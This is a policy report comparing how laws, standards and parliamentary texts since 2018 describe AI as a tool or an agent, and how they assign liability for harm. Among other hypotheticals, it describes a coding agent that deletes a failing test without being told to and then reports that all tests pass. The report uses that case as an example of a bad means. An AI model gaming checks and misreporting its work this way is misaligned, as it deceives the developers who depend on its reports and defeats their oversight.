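# Tool or agent: how official documents have described AI since 2018

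## What it means to call AI a tool or an agent

Since 2018, laws, technical standards, parliamentary reports and regulators' guidance have described artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways, sometimes using both in one document. Under the tool framing, AI is an instrument that people use, and whatever it does counts as the act of a person or a company. Under the agent framing, AI pursues goals and takes actions, and its own behaviour needs governing. The difference is partly verbal, but it bears on who pays for harm and on whether a regulator examines only the people around a system or also the system's conduct.

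The same software can be described as a tool or an agent. Suppose someone asks a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) to draft a letter to a landlord. The person reads the draft, changes a line and posts it. Nothing happens until the person acts, and if the letter is libellous, the sender is the obvious person to hold responsible.

Now suppose the same person gives the same model a web browser and a payment card, tells it to arrange a weekend in Lisbon for under 600 euros, and goes to bed. The model searches, compares hotels, accepts one hotel's cancellation terms and pays. In the morning the person finds that it booked a non-refundable room for the wrong weekend. Under the tool framing, a person delegated the task, a company built the software, and one of them bears the loss. The agent framing also raises the questions of whether the system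 could have spent more than 600 euros, whether anyone can reconstruct what it did at each step, and who could have stopped it halfway. The model is the same in both examples, and only its access to other software and how much the person let it decide alone have changed, so neither description depends on the model alone.

### Three senses of "agent"

Computer scientists, lawyers and moral philosophers use the word "agent" to mean different things. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, apply it to anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators, such as motors or a screen. Even a thermostat meets this definition. They call an agent rational if it picks the actions it expects to score best on some measure of performance. Russell and Norvig concede that a pocket calculator could be treated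 as an agent, though doing so would explain very little. They intend the concept to help analyse systems rather than to sort everything into agents and non-agents. Calling something an agent in this sense does not imply that it is conscious, has rights or can be blamed.

In law, an agent is someone who acts for someone else, the principal. When a travel agent with the client's authority books a hotel, the client owes the hotel the money. The Lisbon booking looks a lot like this. *Tool or Colleague*, an essay against legal personhood for AI, mentions the work of Samir Chopra and Laurence White, two legal theorists who have proposed that the law treat algorithms as agents with duties to their principals. A client can sue a human travel agent who ignores instructions, but software has no money and no standing in court. Calling something an agent in law makes the principal answerable for it,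 which is close to the result of calling it a tool.

A moral agent is someone who can deserve blame, because they understood what they were doing and could have done otherwise.

Official texts use "agent" in several of these senses without distinguishing them. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution that asked for new EU legislation, is an example. In one recital (a numbered statement of reasons at the start of the text), Parliament described robots as "more and more similar to agents that interact with their environment", which is the textbook sense. Four recitals later, the "specific human agent" is a manufacturer, operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided the harm, which is close to the moral sense. Further on, Parliament insisted that victims should not receive less compensation merely because a "non-human agent" did the damage. It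 also worried about machines that choose their counterparts, negotiate terms and conclude contracts, which is what an agent does for a principal in law, though the passage does not use the word. The code of conduct for engineers in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the committee text behind the resolution, treats "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents". These uses are consistent, because a robot can be an agent in Russell and Norvig's sense without being one that can be blamed.

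Before 2018, some official definitions of robots already matched the textbook idea of an agent without using the word "agent". Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, quoted two of them in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. The 2012 technical standard ISO 8373 defines a smart robot as one that senses its environment and adapts its behaviour. A South Korean statute describes a mechanical device that perceives its surroundings, "discerns circumstances, and moves voluntarily".

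### How much weight each kind of text carries

A definition in a statute matters more than the same words in a report, because courts and authorities enforce statutes. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive requires each state to pass its own law to achieve the directive's aims. The recitals before the articles help courts interpret them but create no duties by themselves.

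Intergovernmental recommendations, such as those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), are not legally binding. Governments that sign up to them make a political promise, and the wording often ends up in national law. Technical standards are written by committees of experts at bodies like the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Firms adopt them voluntarily, unless a contract or a law gives them legal weight. The EU deliberately gives some standards this weight. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised for a given law is presumed to meet that law's corresponding requirements.

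Parliamentary committee reports have the least legal force and are often the frankest. A government usually owes the committee only a reply. The European Parliament has a little more leverage. It cannot draft EU laws itself, but the EU treaty lets it request a proposal from the European Commission, which drafts them, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines. Regulators' guidance has more legal weight than committee reports but less than legislation. In it, an authority explains how it interprets the law it enforces. A court may disagree, but few firms want to be the test case.

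The EU's AI Act of 2024, the statute this report cites most, places its duties on people and companies. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally, so the holidaymaker in the Lisbon example, who acts privately, is not one. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and much of the Act's risk classification depends on it. For example, software that its provider intends for filtering job applications generally counts as high-risk, while similar software for booking hotels generally doesn't. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products, so the Act has separate rules for the model and for the systems built on it. Intended purpose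 is easier to define for a tool with a settled use than for a system that will take on any task.

### Electronic persons

The AI Act's drafters had earlier work by the European Parliament to draw on. In January 2015, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics and AI. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist, became rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through Parliament. Parliament adopted the resulting resolution on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions.

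Parliament's argument about liability began with a robot's autonomy, which it defined as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world, free of external control or influence. It added that this autonomy is "of a purely technological nature". The more autonomy robots have, Parliament reasoned, "the less they can be considered to be simple tools" in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user. Existing law assigns liability by tracing harm to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it. The EU's 1985 directive on defective products also allows claims, but only if the victim proves the damage, the defect and the link between them. If a robot that learns from its own experience injured someone in a way nobody could have predicted, and the machine had no defect, the victim would struggle to find anyone to sue.

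Parliament asked the Commission to study several remedies, most of them ordinary: compulsory insurance like that for cars, a compensation fund, limited liability for makers and owners who pay into the fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The last remedy was to create, "in the long run", a specific legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". In the same resolution, Parliament stated that responsibility must, "at least at the present stage", lie with a human. Some press coverage left out these qualifications. Gizmodo, for instance, presented electronic personhood as Parliament's chosen solution and as part of a proposed law, when it was one option that Parliament had asked the Commission to study.

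The idea had already been narrowed during drafting. In the first draft, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), Delvaux called the ordinary rules insufficient and wanted new ones on "how a machine can be held – partly or entirely – responsible". The adopted text only questions whether the ordinary rules suffice, and refers to the liability of "various actors". The draft gave electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", while the final text only makes them pay for damage. The draft, as Nevejans quotes it, also held that the more autonomous the robot, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". The resolution reverses this rule, so that greater autonomy and longer training increase the responsibility of the robot's trainer. By the time of the vote, Parliament had moved towards describing robots as agents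 but back towards holding people responsible.

That didn't satisfy the critics. Nevejans had already told the committee that a legal personality for robots was "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". Nevejans argued that if a human directed the electronic person, as directors do a company, its legal personality would be an elaborate fiction that achieved nothing, and if no human did, the law would have created an actor with no will, feelings or understanding of duty. In either case, insurance and a fund would compensate victims better. To give a robot rights and obligations, Nevejans wrote, was to give them to "what is just a tool". Parliament kept the clause anyway, as Out-Law News reported at the time in *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*.

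Similar arguments came up in the plenary debate on the eve of the vote. According to the European Parliament's verbatim record, Delvaux opened by saying that robots are not human and that nobody proposed to treat them as such. Gilles Lebreton, of the far-right ENF group, objected that electronic personality would free manufacturers and users from all responsibility, which would please powerful lobbies. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a Green, wanted a natural or legal person behind every decision a robot makes. Andrejs Mamikins, a socialist who voted for the resolution, told Parliament that the status could make it easier to compensate victims "when human responsibility cannot be fully attributed". The robotics site Robohub published a similar interpretation, in which electronic personhood is a purely functional legal device for registering, insuring and managing machines, much as the law does with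 corporations.

In spring 2018, while the Commission was preparing its first strategy on AI, Nevejans took the dispute public with an open letter. A call for signatures on the website of SIDO (2018), a French technology trade show, quotes Nevejans describing the letter as a fight "against this drift". The signatories included the roboticists Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila. Gizmodo counted 156 experts from 14 countries, and RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), by a signatory in Utrecht, reports 257 signatories by 8 June.

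The signatories rejected the claim that nobody could prove liability for a self-learning machine. They wrote that it rested on an "overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots" and on science fiction. They also argued against the available models of legal personality. If a robot's status followed that of a human being, the robot would hold human rights, including rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. If it followed that of a company, the robot would need people behind it to represent and direct it, and it has none. They called creating an electronic person "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", according to *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018).

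These arguments are not equally good. The one about capabilities was a judgement on the robots of 2018 and may not hold for later ones. The one about human rights applies more to the 2016 draft than to the adopted text, which no longer mentioned rights for robots. James Hughes, a sociologist who agreed that current robots had no moral standing, told Gizmodo that it was also circular, since it amounted to saying that human rights for robots would violate human rights. The company argument is stronger. Even if an owner or insurer managed the electronic person, as supporters could propose, that owner or insurer could simply pay, and insurance and a fund already cover the case that worried Mamikins. The new status would add a way for makers to limit what they owe. Kate Darling, an expert in robot ethics who had not signed, thought it set the wrong incentives for manufacturers, and observed that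 a cat also makes autonomous decisions but nobody holds it legally responsible. The objectors seem to have had the stronger case on the practical question.

Opponents of electronic personhood were less successful at showing that an autonomous robot can accurately be described as a mere instrument, but they didn't need to show this. Two of them disagreed about whether robots are autonomous in the Parliament's sense, yet agreed about who should pay. The Utrecht signatory asked how anyone could tell that a computer "takes decisions", when one could say the same of the Game of Life, a simple mathematical simulation. The signatory also asked how a machine that somebody built could be free of outside influence. Nevejans had found the Parliament's definition broadly coherent, except for the word "influence", since robots decide on the basis of outside stimuli. A legal text can treat something as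 both a tool and a colleague, and the 2017 resolution comes close to doing so, although the philosopher Mary Midgley, whom *Tool or Colleague* quotes, thought this impossible.

"Tool" was not a default in official texts after 2018, because the European Parliament had already voted for a text in which the word fits less well as autonomy grows. The recital containing the words "simple tools" was disputed enough to get its own roll-call vote, which is listed in Parltrack, a database of the Parliament's work. People who kept the word "tool" had to give reasons, and most of the reasons concerned compensation, incentives and the standing of human beings rather than what software can do. According to The National Law Review, the Commission answered the resolution in May 2017 with plans on product liability, product safety and insurance for autonomous cars. Later EU proposals left out electronic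 persons. Not every later drafter will have had this dispute in mind, but those in Brussels almost certainly knew of it.

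## Definitions in laws and standards, 2018 to 2024

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution described robots as less like "simple tools" the more autonomy they gain. The laws and standards written over the next seven years needed definitions that a company or an official could apply, and most did not call AI either a tool or an agent. Both framings still appear in how the definitions describe who sets the system's goal, whether the system acts or generates outputs, and how far it can work without people.

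The European Commission defined AI in its first AI strategy in April 2018, a policy paper (formally a communication) with no legal force. In August, the US Congress wrote its own definition into section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019, the annual law that sets military policy. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory panel, revised the Commission's wording in December. OECD governments adopted a definition in May 2019, and Congress borrowed most of it for the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal work on AI. Later definitions appeared in the Commission's proposal for the AI Act (2021), the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023), the OECD's revision (November 2023) and the AI Act as adopted (2024).

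| Text | Who sets the goal | What the system does | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission communication, April 2018 | Nobody named | Takes actions | "some degree of autonomy" |
| Section 238(g), August 2018 | Nobody named | Performs tasks, thinks or acts | "without significant human oversight", in one of five alternatives |
| Expert group, December 2018 | A human, according to the accompanying text | Acts | No mention |
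| OECD, May 2019 | Humans | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | Humans | As in the OECD text, and formulates "options for information or action" | No mention |
| AI Act proposal, 2021 | Humans | Generates outputs | Only in a recital |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | Humans | Generates outputs | Separate entry with a strict meaning |
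| NIST framework, January 2023 | Nobody named | Generates outputs | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD revision, November 2023 | Nobody named | Infers how to generate outputs | Systems vary in it |
| AI Act as adopted, 2024 | Nobody named | Infers how to generate outputs | "varying levels of autonomy" |

### From acting to generating outputs

The three texts from 2018 describe AI systems as acting. From 2019 the texts describe them as making predictions, recommendations or decisions, and from 2021 most use the phrase "generate outputs". The drafting records mostly point to reasons for these changes other than making AI sound more like a tool, and the people behind the newer wording still thought of AI as an agent.

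Section 238(g) lists five alternative definitions of AI, and a system needs to fit only one. The third covers systems "designed to think or act like a human". The fifth covers systems "designed to act rationally, including an intelligent software agent or embodied robot". The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) compares the list with a standard scheme that sorts academic definitions by whether a system thinks or acts, and whether it is modelled on human behaviour or on rationality. Mark Dalton, a former US Navy engineer now at the think tank R Street, traces the fifth alternative to Russell and Norvig's textbook. In *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, he also points out that the law doesn't specify how much human oversight is "significant", and that ordinary automation could qualify. This looseness was tolerable because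 the definition helped to decide which projects a senior Pentagon official would coordinate and which budgets counted as AI, and no company faced a fine over it.

The Commission's communication described AI systems as "taking actions – with some degree of autonomy – to achieve specific goals". The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *A definition of AI* (2018) builds on this with the example of a floor-cleaning system. A camera photographs the floor, and a reasoning module works out whether it is dirty and, if so, switches on a vacuum cleaner. The next photograph shows the changed floor. The experts stressed that an actuator could be software, so a system without a body could also act. In their definition, AI systems "act in the physical or digital world" by perceiving, reasoning and deciding on the best action.

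The same experts, whose text gives the fullest account of AI as something that acts, were firm that people set its goals. They wrote that current systems "do not define their own goals", although some have more freedom to choose how to reach them. They listed a machine's ability to define its own purpose among the unsolved problems on the way to general AI. They described AI as "designed by humans", and their definition has no equivalent of the Commission's phrase about autonomy.

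The switch to outputs came only two months later, in February 2019, when the OECD's expert group approved its description of an AI system. The change came abruptly rather than gradually because a different committee was writing. This committee did not reject the idea of agents. *The technical landscape*, a chapter of the OECD's 2019 book on AI, says an AI system is "also referred to as 'intelligent agent'", describes it as made of sensors, operational logic and actuators, and credits Russell and Norvig for the concept. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, compared the OECD's account with Russell and Norvig's textbook and found the two definitions almost identical. The OECD's page *How artificial intelligence works* also has the heading "Machines that perceive, reason, and act".

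The OECD's examples suggest why its experts preferred the word "output" to "action". They wanted a description that was neutral between technologies and broad enough to cover most existing definitions. "Output" covers both a car's decision to brake and the number a credit-scoring system produces, while "action" fits the score badly. After the system produces a score, a bank employee may grant or refuse the loan. In the OECD's scheme, both sensors and actuators can be people, so the employee can be the system's actuator.

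Sun and colleagues object that this solution makes credit scoring a hybrid of human and machine, which isn't what most people mean by an AI system. It also reverses the description of AI as a tool, since the employee carries out what the software has worked out rather than using it. At the other extreme, the OECD says a self-driving car's software can "recommend options for outcomes (to stop or go)", even though the car may have no driver to take the recommendation. In the same passage, the OECD also says the software makes decisions about braking, which seems the better description.

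In its 2022 framework for classifying AI systems, the OECD merged two boxes from its earlier diagram, "Outcomes" and "Acting", and gave simplification as the reason. Sun and colleagues note that its 2024 diagram replaced "acting" with "influence". They think the changes made the framework more abstract but no clearer, and they treat them as well-meant simplification rather than a change of view about what AI is.

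Precision gave lawyers a further reason to define AI by its outputs. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, distinguishes definitions that compare AI with human intelligence from definitions that list technical capabilities. The first kind adapts easily to new technology. The second is more precise, and O'Shaughnessy gives the OECD's list of predictions, recommendations and decisions as an example. Imprecision can delay work. A New York City task force on automated decision systems spent much of its eighteen months on what the term covered, after a city agency argued that a draft definition might include formulas in spreadsheets. Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, similarly argues that the openness of the word "intelligence" suits researchers but not a statute. The Commission's 2018 phrase "display intelligent behaviour"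 would have been hard to enforce.

In 2022 the Czech government, which was chairing the Council of the EU (the body where national governments negotiate laws), proposed changing how the AI Act would sort systems by risk. According to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*, the new test would weigh the system's output "relative to the decision or action taken by a human being". This fits the tool framing, because the system produces an output and a person acts on it. But the test was for classifying risk, and the Council's definition of an AI system still included decisions among the outputs.

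The older American definition also remains in use. *Lineage Entries*, a set of commentaries by Custis, Walker and colleagues (Aspen Digital, 2026), reports that a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office still refers to the definition in section 238(g). Nathan Walker, a scholar of AI ethics and law, calls this a mistake because the 2020 act was meant to unify federal usage and presidents have used its definition in six executive orders on AI. In June 2026 Harrigan, a North Carolina congressman, proposed adding a definition of artificial general intelligence to section 238. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) lists "model autonomy" among that technology's abilities and would leave the 2018 wording unchanged. Officials therefore still use both the 2018 definition, which names software agents, and the 2020 definition, in which humans define the objectives.

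### How the EU definition changed

Of the ten texts, the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act came closest to describing AI as a tool. It defined an AI system as software developed with techniques listed in an annex that could "generate outputs" for "a given set of human-defined objectives". It mentioned autonomy only in a recital. The Commission adapted the OECD's 2019 wording for a law about products. It chose "software" because other EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices, already used that term. It listed techniques so that companies could tell whether the law applied to them. It also added "content" to the OECD's list of outputs, well before text generators became widely known.

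Both of the EU's law-making bodies then changed this definition. In December 2022 the Council dropped the annex and the word "human-defined", and defined an AI system as one with "elements of autonomy" that "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives". National governments were worried that the definition would cover simple software such as spreadsheets. Autonomy returned to the EU's definition to help exclude such software, which didn't require anyone to decide whether AI was an agent.

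The European Parliament's June 2023 definition included "varying levels of autonomy" and "explicit or implicit objectives". *Defining AI Systems* (Karathanasis, 2023) notes that Parliament's stated aim was to align closely with the work of international organisations. On objectives, however, its text matched the OECD wording that governments approved that November, not the wording in force in June. Parliament may have seen a draft, or it and the OECD may have drawn on the same experts.

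NIST was one of three bodies that dropped "human-defined" before the OECD did. Its framework of January 2023 refers to "a given set of objectives", although NIST gave the OECD's 2019 text and ISO/IEC 22989 as its sources and both contain the phrase. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, too late to have prompted the Council's wording, though it probably influenced Parliament's.

The adopted AI Act combines these drafts. It defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works with "varying levels of autonomy", has "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Browne Jacobson's *Step 1* (2024) treats this structure as a way to separate AI from less sophisticated software. Recital 12 explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", which reintroduces, as a noun, the verb "act" that had been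 dropped from the definition. The recital also allows that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a particular setting. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Lack of AI definition gives lawmakers difficult task*, it also calls for close alignment with international organisations and enough flexibility for rapid technical change.

In February 2025 the Commission issued non-binding guidelines on the definition. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the guidelines' seven elements: a machine basis, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs and interaction with the environment. Adaptiveness is optional because the Act covers systems that "may" show it, so a system that never changes after its release can still count as AI.

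### The OECD revision of November 2023

On 8 November 2023 the OECD approved its new definition of an AI system. It covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", whether its objectives are explicit or implicit. The outputs are predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that "can influence physical or virtual environments", and systems differ in autonomy and in adaptiveness after deployment. The definition does not use the word "agent", though Karathanasis credits the reasoning behind it to Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, which treats the agent as its central idea.

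The OECD explained each change at the time. It dropped "human-defined" because objectives can be implicit in the rules that people write, or because a system is "capable of learning new objectives". It added "content" to make clear that the definition covers programs that generate text, video or images, although it considered content to be technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. It replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are also real, since they "accept real actions from the AI system". That last remark suggests that the drafters still thought of AI as acting. The OECD also wanted its definition to match the ones that the EU and Japan were working on.

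A longer explanatory memorandum by the OECD (2024) followed in March. Its authors sort objectives into four kinds, which can overlap in one system, and the OECD's *What is AI?* summarises them:

- Developers write some objectives directly into the system, for example as a formula that the system tries to maximise. A program that plays a game in order to win has an objective like this.
- Other objectives are implicit in rules. A driving system may contain the rule that it must stop at a red light, while the purpose of the rule, avoiding accidents, appears nowhere in the code.
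- A system can also pick up objectives from its training data. A large language model learns to imitate human writing, and its engineers "may not know what objectives are implicit in the data".
- Some systems start without full knowledge of their objectives and learn more about them from people, as a recommender does when it gradually narrows down what a user likes.

The word "implicit" covers two nearly opposite situations. In the red light example, the engineer knows the purpose and the machine has no representation of it. This is ordinary for a tool, since a thermostat has no representation of why people want a warm room either. A language model, however, may have acquired an objective that the engineer doesn't know about. That is much harder to fit into the tool framing, and it seems the better reason for deleting "human-defined".

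In the memorandum, the OECD also ranks outputs by how much they leave for people to do. Predictions are the least autonomous and decisions the most, because with a decision the system affects its surroundings itself or directs something else to do so. For example, a car's software might predict that a shape ahead is a pedestrian, recommend that the driver brake, or apply the brakes. The OECD's definition therefore still includes what the 2018 texts called acting, as the most autonomous kind of output.

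The OECD memorandum defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated the task. Autonomy is therefore something people grant, and the memorandum adds that a system's objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who began its development. But it notes that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives and that some set objectives for other systems. It also mentions misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what people intended.

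Adaptiveness raises a more practical problem. The OECD warns that if a system keeps learning after its release, later changes may invalidate the safety checks it passed beforehand. Somebody would have to vouch for every future version under every possible stream of data, which is far harder than vouching for one fixed version. Automated testing during each update might help. Like the agent framing, this concern is about how a system behaves over time, but it also applies to a music recommender that nobody would call an agent.

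Critics have attacked both the old wording and the new. Christine Custis, a computer scientist who served on an OECD expert group, argues in the collection by Custis and colleagues that "human-defined" was already too narrow. Custis cites the AI company Anthropic's method of training models with the help of other models, in which people supply general principles and the models do much of the rest. Walker makes a similar complaint about the American act of 2020. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks instead that the OECD made its definition worse by dropping "human-defined". A system asked for a sandwich may work out by itself that it has to fetch the bread, Mitchell writes, but a person still set the goal. Without the phrase, Mitchell argues, AI seems to exist "outside of human creation", with a mystique that feeds hype. Mitchell also dislikes "infers",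 because it suggests thinking to most readers and doesn't fit older programs that follow fixed rules.

Mitchell is right that the definition no longer mentions a person. The OECD evidently agrees that a person is involved, since its memorandum traces every objective back to a human, but a legislator who copies the definition may leave the memorandum out. Colorado's 2024 law on AI, for instance, covers systems with "any explicit or implicit objective". Walker's suggestion for a new US definition, "direct or indirect human-defined objectives", would have kept the person in and still covered Mitchell's sandwich example. It would work less well for an objective that the system picked up from its data and that nobody wanted, because humans indirectly defined that objective only in the sense that they wrote the data.

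The OECD states that its definition "intentionally does not address the issue of liability" and that responsibility "ultimately rests with humans". It leaves the details to each country. Removing "human-defined" therefore did not shift blame from people to machines. Sun and colleagues still see a difficulty, because the OECD could leave its terms loose in a non-binding text, but the EU then put them in a law that has to assign duties to particular firms.

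### Autonomy in the technical standards

ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The same list of terms defines an "AI agent" as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. The standard thus treats humans as the source of a system's objectives but refers to an agent's goals as its own.

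The standard reconciles these by distinguishing automated systems from autonomous ones. A system is automated if it works without human intervention under specified conditions. It is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or its range of intended uses without outside intervention, control or oversight. Systems between full human control and autonomy have degrees of heteronomy, the standard's term for operation under outside constraint. By this measure, a driverless taxi is highly automated but not autonomous, because it can't change its own goal or intended uses.

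The 2022 standard explains why it avoids the popular use of "autonomous". In legal theory, according to the standard, autonomy means self-government, and even the most advanced AI systems don't govern themselves but run on algorithms and obey their operators' commands. This is the clearest case in these texts of a committee choosing its words to keep AI from sounding like an independent actor. The argument is partly about the meaning of a word, but the claim that systems obey their operators is a factual one about the systems of 2022, and it could become false even if the standard stays the same.

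Other official texts require much less for a system to count as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service quotes a US military definition of autonomy as being "self-governing in order to achieve an assigned task". A drone that picks its own route to a target someone else chose could count as autonomous under this definition and in OECD usage, but under ISO/IEC 22989 it is merely automated. The European Parliament's 2017 definition, which required freedom from external control or influence when taking decisions, is somewhere in between.

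NIST took "engineered" from ISO and "varying levels of autonomy" from the OECD. ISO and the OECD mean different things by "autonomy", and NIST's phrase makes sense only if autonomy is a matter of degree, as it is for the OECD.

### A coding agent under each definition

Suppose a developer at an insurance company tells a 2026 coding agent to fix a rounding error in the program that calculates premiums and make sure all the automated tests pass. The agent is a large language model with access to the company's code and a command line. It reads the files, runs the tests, rewrites two functions and installs a missing software package. It prompts a second agent to update the documentation. It also deletes a test that keeps failing, though nobody told it to, and then reports that all tests pass.

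The 2018 texts easily cover an AI agent that deletes a developer's tests. The Commission's communication includes systems that are "purely software-based, acting in the virtual world" and that take actions to achieve specific goals. Section 238(g), which concerns the Pentagon, includes an "intelligent software agent" that achieves goals by planning, reasoning and acting. If the developer is away, the section's first alternative probably applies too, because it covers systems working "without significant human oversight". The expert group's definition covers systems that, "given a complex goal", "act in the physical or digital world". Its phrase "according to pre-defined parameters" fits less well, because no one set a parameter about deleting tests. The model's internal numbers, which training fixed in advance, could count as such parameters, although the experts may not have meant that.

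Under the OECD's 2019 definition, the developer's request supplies the "human-defined objectives", and the edits, the installation and the deletion are "decisions influencing real or virtual environments". If the agent had only generated code, it would be less clear that the definition applied, because, as O'Shaughnessy observed, the 2019 wording arguably left out systems that generate content, and code is content. The American act of 2020 uses the same words, so it has the same gap. It adds that AI systems "abstract such perceptions into models". This describes a language model's training better than what the model does with the insurer's files, but a court would probably not exclude the agent on that ground.

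The European Commission's 2021 proposal covers a coding agent that deletes a test to make the tests pass. The agent is software, machine learning was on the proposal's list of techniques, and the listed outputs include both "content" and "decisions". NIST's definition also covers the agent because it makes decisions that influence virtual environments. Under ISO/IEC 22989, it is both an AI system and an AI agent, and it is automated but not autonomous. Deleting the test makes that last label debatable. The agent had permission to change the code, and it met its human-defined objective of passing the tests in a way that defeated the objective's purpose. "Automated" still seems right, because the agent chose a bad means but did not change its goal.

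The OECD's 2023 definition and the adopted AI Act cover the agent in the same words. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", its code is "content", and each command is a "decision". Only the OECD's explanations come close to describing the rest of the episode. In their terms, an unwanted tendency to remove failing tests could be an objective implicit in the training data or a sub-objective the agent formed, and the request to the second agent is one system setting an objective for another.

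All ten definitions therefore cover the coding agent, and nearly all also cover a spam filter, which infers from an email whether to send it to the junk folder. The agent and the filter differ in how many steps they take, what software they can reach and whether anyone checks a step before it takes effect. The phrases about autonomy and oversight relate to such checks, but no definition sets a threshold for them, and none uses the number of steps a system takes or the commands it may run as a criterion.

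## Rules on who is responsible for what AI does

The definitions of AI written since 2018 cover a coding agent that deletes a developer's tests, but they don't specify who is responsible for the deletion. Other documents do, and nearly all of them hold a person or a company responsible, with good reason, because a program has no money to pay compensation and can't go to prison. If the law blamed the program anyway, its owner would have a motive to give it the riskiest work. Courts therefore have to find a person responsible, and calling AI a tool is a reminder of this.

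This is the strongest form of the tool framing, and it holds however capable the software is. Neither a spreadsheet nor a system that runs a project for weeks can pay a court judgment. But the argument is about who is responsible for what AI does, and it leaves open whether AI itself acts. Several of the most important legal texts describe AI as acting, even autonomously, and still hold only people responsible.

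### Contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is an American model law of 1999. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted it. It has rules for "electronic agents", meaning programs that start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can conclude a binding contract even if nobody knew about the deal or its terms. According to the drafters' official comment, the intention required for a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

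The comment limits an electronic agent, despite its name, to a "tool function". The person who employs the program is generally responsible for the results, because a tool has "no independent volition of its own". The comment also describes a program that, once switched on, can approach and answer other parties with no further attention from its owner. It anticipates that programs might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and leaves it to the courts to read the definition accordingly.

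The drafters' reason for binding the owner fits a 2026 shopping agent less well than it fitted the ordering systems of 1999. It is still fair for the owner to bear the program's bad purchases, because the owner chose to use it and benefits when it finds a bargain.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, concludes that AI shopping agents can probably bind their users, but that people can undo a purchase if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error. This exception seems narrower than the think tank suggests, because the official comment limits it to errors that an individual makes when dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. For example, a shopper who types the wrong date into a hotel's booking program and never sees a confirmation screen can cancel, if they act promptly and have not benefited from the booking. According to the comment, the ordinary law of mistake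 applies when an electronic agent makes the error.

If American law governed the Lisbon booking, the traveller whose own agent chose the wrong weekend would probably have to pay the hotel. The traveller could try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent, but its terms may disclaim responsibility. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts might refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all the responsibility on the user, but users can't rely on this.

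Companies can't exclude the exception by contract, so they add confirmation prompts and spending limits. The Future of Privacy Forum gives this as one reason many shopping agents still don't operate entirely by themselves.

### Weapons and inventions

In November 2019 the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. One says that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that this applies throughout a weapon's life cycle. Another calls for a responsible chain of human command and control. A third warns policymakers that these technologies "should not be anthropomorphized".

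The same governments called the weapons "autonomous" throughout, and evidently saw no contradiction in refusing to treat them as soldiers. The warning also has a practical purpose, because once people say that a weapon "decided" to fire, they may stop asking who chose the target area, who approved the software and who could have called the weapon back.

The principles give less guidance on which person is accountable, and for what. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. He reasoned that the programmer may have warned of attacks on the wrong target, the commander could not predict what the weapon would do, and the machine cannot suffer punishment. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who carefully fielded a weapon that then attacked a hospital may not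 have committed one. The state may still owe reparations. The principle that accountability can't pass to a machine doesn't by itself guarantee that any individual is accountable.

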